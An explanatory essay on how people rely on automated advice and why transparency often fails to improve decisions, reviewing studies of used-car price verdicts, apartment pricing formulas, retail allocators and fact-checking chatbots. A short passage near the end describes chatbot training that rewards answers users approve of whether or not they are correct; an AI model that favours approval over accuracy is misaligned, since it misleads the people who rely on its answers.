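# How People Respond to Automated Advice, and Why It Limits What Transparency Can Achieve

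## What transparency is for when people act on automated advice

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, score, recommendation or answer and leaves the decision to them. Banks, hospitals, courts and shops use decision aids, and a chatbot becomes one whenever somebody asks it what to do. Transparency means giving someone true information about such a system: how it works, why it gave an output, how often it errs, or that it is in use.

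Suppose someone wants to buy a used car. The listing shows photographs, the mileage, the year of registration and the asking price, and an app rates the price as reasonable. The app is right about three times in four. The buyer would like to accept its rating only when it is right, but nothing on the screen shows whether it is. It seems natural to want more information on the screen.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in an experiment. They gave 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or appraising used cars, 16 real listings each, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had already judged which prices were reasonable, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for 75% of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. A second also saw the separate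 verdicts it reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all of these.

Most calls for transparency rest on the hope behind that fourth display, that informed people will accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* gives a current version of this hope, that an interface showing uncertainty and reasons helps people know when to look harder and when to defer. The car experiment appears to support this, since people with the fullest display decided correctly 66.9% of the time, against 61.8% for people with the bare verdict. But these accuracy figures can't show whether people had become better at spotting a bad verdict.

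### Who receives the information and who gains from it

People want transparency for different reasons. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, listed eight purposes and distinguished the audience of an explanation, who receives it, from the beneficiary, who gains when the audience has it.

| Purpose | Audience | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Find faults in the system and improve it | Developer | Society broadly |
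| Predict what the system will do in unforeseen circumstances, and build a sense of trust | User | Society broadly |
| Grasp the system's strengths and limits, and overcome a reasonable fear of the unknown | The public | Society broadly |
| Check one prediction or decision, and challenge it (a refused loan, a sentence) | User | Society broadly |
| Audit a decision in detail, above all after an accident, and assign liability | Expert, perhaps a regulator | Society broadly |
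| Monitor and test against safety standards | Whoever runs the tests | Society broadly |
| Make the user comfortable enough to keep using the system | User | Deployer |
| Lead the user to some action, such as a purchase | User | Deployer |

The deployer is the company or public body that owns the system and releases it to users. For every row that benefits society, Weller required the explanation to be faithful, meaning it conveys a true understanding and hides no important detail. He conceded that nobody had a good practical test of faithfulness.

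The form of the information also varies with the purpose. Some purposes require a general picture of how the system behaves, while others require an explanation in the narrow sense, which is information about why the system gave a particular output. If a model is interpretable, a person can read and apply its rule (such as a short list of if-then conditions), so the rule serves as the explanation. Nobody can read a black-box model's rule that way, so a second program has to construct an explanation afterwards, which may not match what the model computed. Such explanations can still be very useful to a developer. In Weller's example, a classifier separates wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer who sees the snow highlighted learns that good test scores will not carry over to huskies photographed in winter.

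Transparency that helps a developer may do little for anyone else. Yeung and Weller, in *Transparency theory for data-driven decision making*, contrast developers, who want to understand the whole system, with people affected by a decision, who want to know how it was made and whether they have grounds to contest it. Decision aids put another person between these two, such as a doctor, judge or car buyer, who has to act on the output. Of Weller's purposes, checking a single prediction comes closest to what that person needs. But the same explanation can serve that purpose or merely make the user comfortable. If a screen says "The price is reasonable because the mileage is low for the car's age", a careful buyer can check the mileage, but a hurried one may take the1 explanation as a reason to stop looking.

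Weller illustrated the danger with an old experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who sent researchers to jump the queue at a library copying machine. When the researcher only asked to use the machine, 60% of people agreed. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised this to 94%, and adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, raised it to 93%. The experiment involved a small favour between strangers, so it isn't direct evidence about software, but it shows how a reason can win compliance without carrying information. A deployer can also win compliance without using empty reasons, because there are usually many faithful explanations of one output and the deployer can choose the most persuasive one.

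Honest information that everybody receives can also leave everybody worse off, because people act on it. Weller borrowed an example from traffic theory. Six drivers travel between two towns, three by each of two roads. Each road has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 minutes per car on it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. Each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. Then all six learn of a link between the two narrow stretches, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute per car. A single driver who tries it gets through in 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, so drivers switch until two cars take each of the three possible routes. Each narrow stretch then carries four cars, and every trip takes 40 + 52 = 92 minutes, nine minutes longer than before, even though nobody misled the drivers and each chose sensibly.

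Weller concluded that transparency is sometimes a means and should not become the goal. The goal for a driverless car is few deaths, and good safety tests might prevent more of them than a full understanding of the software would. The goal for a decision aid is good decisions, so any disclosure should be judged by what people do after seeing it.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is how a person responds to advice, whether by accepting, adjusting or rejecting it. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

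Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. In their words, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes too long, and a clerk may distrust a score but follow it because the job requires it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system rather than the person. So a survey finding that an explanation raised people's trust does not show that the system deserved that trust or that anyone made better decisions.

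Lee and See also distinguished the calibration of trust from its resolution. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how finely that trust varies with differences in what the machine can do. A car buyer who has 75% confidence in every verdict of an app that is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and so cannot tell which verdicts to reject.

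### Too much reliance and too little

Research on over-reliance grew out of studies of control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered plants where an automatic controller ran the process and a human operator watched for faults. The operator had to check the work of a controller that management had installed because it did the job better than the operator could. Bainbridge pointed out that, in vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, she argued, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And when a computer can process more factors than a person, and faster, the operator can only ask whether the result looks acceptable, and must rely on the same judgement the computer was supposed to improve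 on. She called this "an impossible task". The European Union's AI Act now places a duty of human oversight on people in much the same position.

Bainbridge's remedy was an early argument for interpretable models. If a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and criteria the person can understand, and work slowly enough for the person to follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. She also described the opposite failure, at an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

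In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on human performance. Researchers have since used a narrower term, "automation bias", for people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including their own. Lee and See describe a case of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course until it ran aground, and a case of disuse in which operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

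In Parasuraman and Riley's account, disuse commonly begins with false alarms, which become more common when designers forget how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. Over a thousand hours, the operator hears about eleven alarms, ten of them false. An operator who stops responding has correctly learned that most of the alarms are false, but will miss the real fault.

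The idea of under-reliance also comes from the study of forecasts. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) trace the evidence that algorithms predict more accurately than people to the psychologists Paul Meehl, in 1954, and Robyn Dawes, in 1979. People continued to prefer human judgement, though not under all conditions. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people reject an algorithm's advice but would accept the same or worse advice from a person. Later research looked for this pattern in laboratories and in a retailer's stockrooms.

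Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, place the two failures at opposite ends of a spectrum, with opposition, or extreme distrust, at one end and loafing, or extreme complacency, at the other. They call the ideal midpoint algorithmic vigilance. They doubt that explanations are the best way to get people there, and suggest that figures on a system's confidence and past performance may be more useful. The evidence on this is divided. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which information about how the automation worked made people's use of it more accurate, but information about its confidence did not. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) that greater transparency helps only once a person is paying attention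 to the system.

One weakness of describing reliance as a spectrum is that it suggests people need only move toward the middle, as if only the amount of reliance mattered. A buyer who accepts three in four verdicts at random is in the middle of the spectrum but is not vigilant at all, because they aren't judging which verdicts to accept.

### The arithmetic of following advice

A little algebra makes the point exact. Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a price is reasonable. Let p be the probability that the aid is right. Let a be the rate at which people accept its advice when it is right, and b the rate at which they accept it when it is wrong. With only two answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice lands on the right answer, so

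accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The first term counts the good advice that people accepted, the second the bad advice that they rejected.

Suppose people accept the aid's advice at a rate of a = 0.90 when it is right and b = 0.60 when it is wrong, and the aid is right 80% of the time. Their accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80. If an explanation makes them slightly more willing to accept any recommendation, raising both rates by 0.05, accuracy becomes 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.83. An evaluator who saw this increase would probably recommend the explanation. But if the same people get the same explanation on cases where the aid is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls from 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.60 to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.59.

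In both settings the gap between a and b, which reflects how well people tell good advice from bad, stays at 30 points. If both rates rise by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)·d, so it improves only if the aid is right more than half the time. No organisation would knowingly deploy an aid that gets 60% of yes/no questions wrong, but an aid that is right on 80% of cases overall can be right on only 40% of some unusual group of them, and that group is where the organisation most needs its staff to object.

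The car buyers behaved much like the people in this example. Between the barest and the fullest display, acceptance of right verdicts rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of wrong verdicts fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Acceptance of wrong verdicts, b, therefore rose from 56.2% to 64.6%, and the gap between the two acceptance rates barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. With p at 0.75, the formula gives the accuracies that Mishra and colleagues measured, 61.8% and 66.9%. If buyers had shifted in the same way with an app that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fullest display would have lowered their accuracy. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored about 75%, higher than the average in any of the four groups.

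The separate verdicts seem to have worked by persuasion. When the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had made it equally accurate whether the two agreed or not. When the two disagreed, people decided much as they would have without seeing them. The size of these effects is uncertain, because wrong verdicts made up only a quarter of the trials and the fall in overrides across the four groups was too small to rule out chance. Comparing everyone who did not see the separate verdicts with everyone who did gives a clearer result, a fall in overrides from 41.9% to 35.8%.

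Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. In one experiment with 359 participants, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, those who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The 12.9-point gap is close to the car buyers' gap, but overall acceptance was much higher. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants got about 46% of answers correct without help, 71% when the chatbot was right, and 31% when it was wrong. On those figures, a chatbot that is right more than about 38% of the time raises the average score of people who seldom catch its mistakes. Even people who rely on a system far too much can score higher with it if it is right often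 enough, which is part of the reason over-reliance persists.

Other simple measures, such as the overall share of advice that people follow, have similar blind spots. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong advice, but 33.3% if they override only right advice.

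Resistance to wrong advice is no better as a measure on its own. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice cut performance from 0.512 to 0.340. Participants who did better against the misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 items where the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42), so much of what looked like good judgement may have been a general reluctance to take advice.

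To see how advice affects a particular judgement, researchers ask people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They can then calculate relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and relative self-reliance, which is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on it. Asking for a first answer may also change how people treat the advice, and few workplaces require one.

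Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that went beyond trust and simple agreement. Twenty of them used the two-step method. Among the results they could classify, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. Explanations that pointed to similar examples or influential features mostly had no clear effect. Methods that made people think before accepting advice did better. Twenty of the studies used lay participants, so the review provides little evidence about doctors or judges.

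### How people's responses come back

The formula treats p, a and b as fixed, but in practice they drift, partly because of feedback loops, in which people's responses to a system change the data, rules or training that produce its later outputs.

One cause is the user's loss of skill. Bainbridge observed that skills decay without practice, and that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A person who has stopped making the judgement unaided gets worse at noticing a bad recommendation, so b rises even though the machine stays the same. If the organisation then uses its staff's overrides to correct the system, it is relying on weaker judgement than before.

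Transparency can also change the behavior of the people a system judges. Someone who learns what the system measures can game it by changing the measurement without changing what it is meant to indicate. Weller warned that publishing all of a system's code and data makes gaming easier, and phone users in Kenya could have done so when researchers told them a scoring rule. Gaming lowers p, but the score on the decision-maker's screen looks the same as before. Disclosure can also prompt real improvement, as when a borrower who learns that late payments count starts to pay on time. The two responses can be hard to distinguish from the data alone.

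The last route is training. Chatbot developers use people's ratings and choices to shape the next version, so answers that people approve of become more common, whether or not they are correct. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident in their answers when they had the chatbot, even when it was wrong. Users who are confident in a wrong answer have no reason to rate it down, so developers receive good ratings for mistakes.

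## Showing people how a price model works: the apartment experiments

Bainbridge argued that people who check a computer's decisions need to understand its methods. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments that tested whether understanding a model helps people use it. The 3,800 participants, online workers in the United States, had a pricing model to help them estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for.

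### One model, four displays

Each apartment description gave eight facts, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance to the subway. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used all eight facts. Some people saw the weight the model gave each fact, while others saw only a box labelled "model" and the price it produced. The researchers tuned the two versions to give the same rounded price for every apartment except one, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the display.

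The two-input model is simple enough to state in full:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Both versions account for 82% of the variation in prices, but they add $350,000 for every extra bathroom, even in a tiny apartment. To exploit this flaw, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, but would price it at $816,000 if it had only one bathroom. They also picked a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The formula prices it at $1,190,000.

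The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Each practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's price and then the true one. They then moved on to twelve new apartments, whose true prices they did not see. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The two unusual apartments always came last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. A fifth group worked without a model.

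### Simulating, following and correcting the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported the following averages. The first three columns of figures cover the ten ordinary apartments, and the last covers the invented one, which the model priced at $1.5 million.

| Display | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error of own estimate | Own estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
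|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, workings visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight inputs, workings visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two inputs, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight inputs, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

People who saw the two-input formula were much better at simulating the model, that is, at predicting its price. People who saw eight weights made the worst guesses of the four groups, worse even than people who saw no weights.

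Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers had expected people's estimates to stay closer to the model's prices with the visible two-input model than with the eight-input black box, but the gaps were $155,000 and $151,000 respectively, a difference well within chance. Following the two-input model more closely would have made estimates more accurate. Based on the errors the researchers list for the ten ordinary apartments, that model was off by about $178,000 on average, less than any group of people using it. People without a model were off by $331,000. Having a model therefore improved accuracy a great deal on ordinary apartments, while the choice of display made little difference.

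Seeing the model's workings made people's estimates for the three-bathroom apartment worse. They guessed about $125,000 higher, on average, than people with a black box. The group that understood the model best stayed closest to its price for this apartment, which was the least accurate price it gave. People who saw the workings also made larger errors on the real two-bathroom apartment, but the four groups did not differ reliably in how far they moved from the model's price. People with no model priced that apartment more accurately than people who had one.

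On the ordinary apartments, however, people who saw the weights ended up slightly further from the model's prices, by about $12,000, than people who did not. A test in the appendix of the 2018 version suggests that this difference was not due to chance (p = 0.016). Those who saw the weights departed a little more from good prices and a little less from a very bad one, which is the reverse of appropriate reliance.

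The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results held. For the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at $150,000, people who could see the model's workings gave $146,000 and $136,000, and people with a black box gave $132,000 and $122,000. However, a difference in confidence disappeared. In the first experiment, people had reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-input model than in the eight-input black box.

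### Information overload and anchoring

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

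Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees advice of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Again, the visible two-input model had no more influence than the eight-input black box. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no difference either. But this time, people who saw the model's workings corrected it on the unusual apartments as well as everyone else did.

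Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. One was information overload, meaning that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment, so they missed its odd layout. People who had already priced the apartment had at least looked at it. The other was anchoring, in which a visible number pulls an estimate toward it. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's price still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had guessed high. Those with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and started from a better number.

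To separate these reasons, the fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-input model and dropped the guessing step. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which asked them to take this into account. Without the warning, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million when people could see the model's workings and $1.32 million when they couldn't. With the warning, it was $1.27 million in both groups. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the gap from $110,000 to about $50,000, which was too small to rule out chance.

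The gap appeared even when nobody had guessed the model's price, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it. Overload alone doesn't explain it well either, because in the first two experiments the people who saw two weights stayed closer to the bad price than those who saw eight. The warning doesn't show whether people overlooked the bathrooms or noticed them but assumed the formula was right, since it would help in both cases. Nobody recorded where participants looked or asked them to think aloud.

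The researchers' practical suggestions are better supported than their psychological explanations. They proposed warning users about unusual cases, asking for users' own estimates first, and hiding the model's workings until users ask to see them. Warnings would require a second program that can recognise unusual cases, whereas in the experiment the researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them. In a small preliminary study of asking for estimates first, people who used the visible two-input model were soon giving estimates close to its prices before seeing them, probably because they had learned the weights. That may be good training, but it means their estimates no longer provide an independent check on the model.

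Transparency did help the researchers in these experiments. They read the weights, saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, and designed an apartment to expose the fault. They had time to study the formula and a reason to look for its weaknesses. By contrast, participants in the first experiment were paid a flat $2.50 regardless of their accuracy.

### Why explanations win acceptance for wrong advice

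An explanation gives reasons for one output, whereas a formula describes how a model treats every case, so an explanation might seem better suited to exposing a bad output. In early studies, people with explanations often scored higher than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the systems in those studies were more accurate than the people using them. In one study, people identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the system, which reached 87.0% by itself. As the accuracy formula implies, anything that made people defer more would have improved their score.

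Bansal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,626 people in which the system was about as accurate as its users. The tasks were judging whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, and for the logic questions it was a written argument. On all three tasks, people with the system did better than either people or the system alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only the system's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

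One likely cause is that such explanations show only the evidence for the answer the system has already chosen. If a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, highlighting the praise may lead the reader to stop before the complaint. In a pilot study with 150 workers, highlighting the words that supported each answer made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did better overall with the one-sided version. The researchers then tried showing both sides only when the system was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

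A reason may also persuade people who hardly consider it. In Langer's copying-machine experiment, the empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real one when the favour was small. People paid attention to the reason's content only once the favour was noticeably inconvenient. When the researcher asked to copy 20 pages instead of five, 24% agreed without any reason, 24% with the empty reason, and 42% with the real one.

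Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 software study in which Malin Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations can increase trust in a system. Trust is an attitude, so this is weak evidence about what people will do, especially when a mistake would have consequences for them. Langer's result with the larger request suggests that empty explanations should stop working in those cases.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

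Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh effort against reward when deciding how to use advice, so over-reliance is not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. People can do the task themselves, use the explanation to check the advice, or accept the advice without checking. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. The explanations in many earlier experiments did not. For instance, reading an explanation of an answer about a passage takes roughly as much effort as reading the passage.

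In a simplified version of the account, let q be the probability that the advice is wrong and L the loss from a mistake. A check that catches every mistake is worth q·L, so people will check if doing so takes less than q·L worth of effort. Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time and a mistake costs $1, so checking is worth 20 cents. If doing the task alone takes 50 cents' worth of effort and studying the explanation takes 40 cents' worth, a sensible person accepts the advice unchecked. If a clearer explanation takes only 5 cents' worth of effort to study, the same person checks.

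Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, as in most earlier research. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the final experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

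These results are good evidence that explanations can sometimes reduce over-reliance. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone who traces a proposed route can see whether it reaches the exit. A reader of the apartment formula can check its arithmetic just as easily, but that doesn't show whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000, so the price is as hard to verify as it was without the formula.

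The account also implies that people will check advice less often as systems improve. If the advice is wrong only 2% of the time, the check in the example is worth 2 cents, which is less than the value of the time needed to study even the clear explanation. It may then be reasonable for an individual to accept all the advice, but staff who do so will miss the rare mistakes their organisation relies on them to catch.

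Designers can also change the balance by making people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of right advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so companies that sell decision aids have little reason to adopt those designs.

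### Two experiments from 2026

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is a recent test of both views. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice changed little, from 60.0% to 62.3%, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the two effects. These figures fit well with a small general increase in acceptance, of the kind that Bansal and colleagues described.

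The result also fits the cost-of-checking account. The explanations drew on the car's specifications and visible condition, which participants could already see in the listing. To check the verdict, they still had to know what similar cars sell for. They were paid a fixed £2.50 for taking part, so mistakes didn't reduce their pay. Because Mishra and colleagues did not vary the effort of checking or the reward for accuracy, we can't tell from their experiment which of the two views is right.

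They also found that the separate photograph and specification verdicts swayed buyers only when the two agreed. Displaying two verdicts that agreed raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Buyers could check agreement at a glance, but it didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. Making a check easier helps only if the check can distinguish good advice from bad. The buyers couldn't learn that this one didn't, because they received no feedback on their decisions.

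*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave people something more useful to check, the documents behind a language model's verdicts. The 208 participants assessed eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open each of the two documents behind the verdict with one click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could either use a verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

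| Text shown with the verdict | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Restatement of the verdict and the certainty figure | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the three groups were too small to rule out chance. The restatement is close to an empty explanation, yet people rated its usefulness at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.1 when the text gave reasons for the verdict. Since every group saw some text, the experiment can't show whether an empty explanation leads to more acceptance than no explanation.

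People in all three groups used right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the gap among car buyers was about 9 to 13 points, depending on the display. Easy access to the documents is a plausible reason for the difference. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. This fits the explanation based on the effort of checking, but the comparison between the two experiments is loose. Every participant had the documents, so we don't know how people would have done without them. Participants could also reject advice by asking for more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

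People partly relied on explanations instead of reading the documents. Of those who saw only the restatement, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw reasons for the certainty. The extra reading did not measurably improve their decisions, so the explanations may have saved effort without making decisions much worse. Skipping the documents is riskier when an explanation misstates what they say, because the reader will not find the error.

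The certainty figure had much the same effect as agreement between the car verdicts. Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that high certainty was no more common among right verdicts than among wrong ones. People still used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. A certainty figure that tracks errors could help people decide when to check a verdict more carefully, but a user who sees only the percentage can't tell whether it tracks errors.

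Explanations sometimes expose a mistake. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less specifically on wrong answers. One of Warren and colleagues' participants said, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But readers can only spot a mistake this way if it shows in the text. The $1.5 million apartment price contained no contradiction, since the arithmetic was correct and the mistake was valuing a third bathroom as much as a first.

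## Store allocators who overruled the simpler algorithm

In the apartment experiments, people used a price formula for a few minutes and had little to gain from using it well. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with people who were making decisions as part of their job. They were allocators at Tapestry, the New York fashion company behind Coach and Kate Spade, who decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out and loses sales, and if they send too many, it holds stock that could have sold elsewhere.

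### Two algorithms for one job

For half of the decisions, allocators got a recommendation from a rule they could read, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model they could not read, which used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Brown's MIT Sloan article on the experiment, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, reports that both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

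Allocators could see how the simpler rule reached its recommendations, as an invented example shows. Suppose the rule weights the last three weeks' sales by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, starting with the most recent. A store sold 4 handbags last week and 10 in each of the two weeks before, so the rule recommends sending 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 7. An allocator who had planned to send 10 can immediately see that one poor week lowered the number, but would see only the number if the recommendation came from the machine-learning model.

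When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the unreadable model's recommendations more often than the readable rule's, and they made better decisions with it. The two algorithms performed about equally well, so the difference probably came from how the allocators used the recommendations. As Brown describes it, overruling the readable rule led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. This was under-reliance, and it was greater with the algorithm the allocators understood better.

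### Arguing with the rule

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten who made allocation decisions, two managers and two algorithm developers). When the readable rule gave a surprising number, allocators looked at its inputs and made up a story about how they led to the result, which gave them a reason to overrule the rule. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject a readable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process.

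The allocators may have understood the rule, since a weighted average of three numbers is easy to follow. They understood demand less well, and the rule contains no information about why a handbag sells. In the invented example, one allocator might remember that it rained last week, dismiss the 4 as a fluke and send 12. Another might know that the store ran out of the bag on Wednesday, so the 4 reflects an empty shelf. The second allocator has found a real fault, because the rule can't distinguish weak demand from missing stock, while the first may only have found an excuse. Both explanations fit the numbers on the screen, and the allocators can't test either one from there.

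A little algebra shows how knowledgeable people can make a recommendation worse. Suppose the algorithm is typically off by 10 items and the allocator's own estimate by 20, and that the two errors are unrelated and average out to zero. If the allocator gives their own estimate a weight of w and the recommendation a weight of 1 − w, the typical error of the final number is

error = √[(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 20²]

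Accepting the recommendation (w = 0) gives an error of 10. The best weight on the allocator's own estimate is 0.2, which reduces the error to 8.9 because that estimate, though weaker, contains some information the algorithm lacks. At w = 0.4 the error is back to 10. Allocators who feel as reliable as the algorithm will weight the two estimates equally, and at w = 0.5 the error is 11.2, worse than accepting the recommendation. Seeing the rule doesn't make an allocator's own estimate more accurate, but if it makes them more confident in it, w rises.

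*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) supports part of this account with another field experiment, on explanations that list the features behind a prediction. Such lists encourage people to think about causes, and people draw on their existing beliefs about them. This led to confirmation bias, a tendency to favour whatever fits what one already thinks, and the explanations affected people's confidence in the predictions unevenly. An allocator who believes that rain explains bad weeks will find it easy to fault a three-week average whenever it has rained.

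### The colleagues who helped build the other model

The interviews also turned up a reason unrelated to readability, which was that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. When they were unsure what would sell, the involvement of people with similar knowledge and experience reassured them. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". In a passage that Brown quotes, they attribute the higher acceptance to peer involvement combined with a model that allocators could not interrogate.

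This makes it hard to say how much transparency mattered. Separating the effect of readability from that of colleagues' involvement would require testing a readable and an unreadable model, each built with and without the allocators' colleagues. Tapestry's experiment compared a readable model with an unreadable one that colleagues had helped to build, so the difference in acceptance could come from either factor or from an interaction between them.

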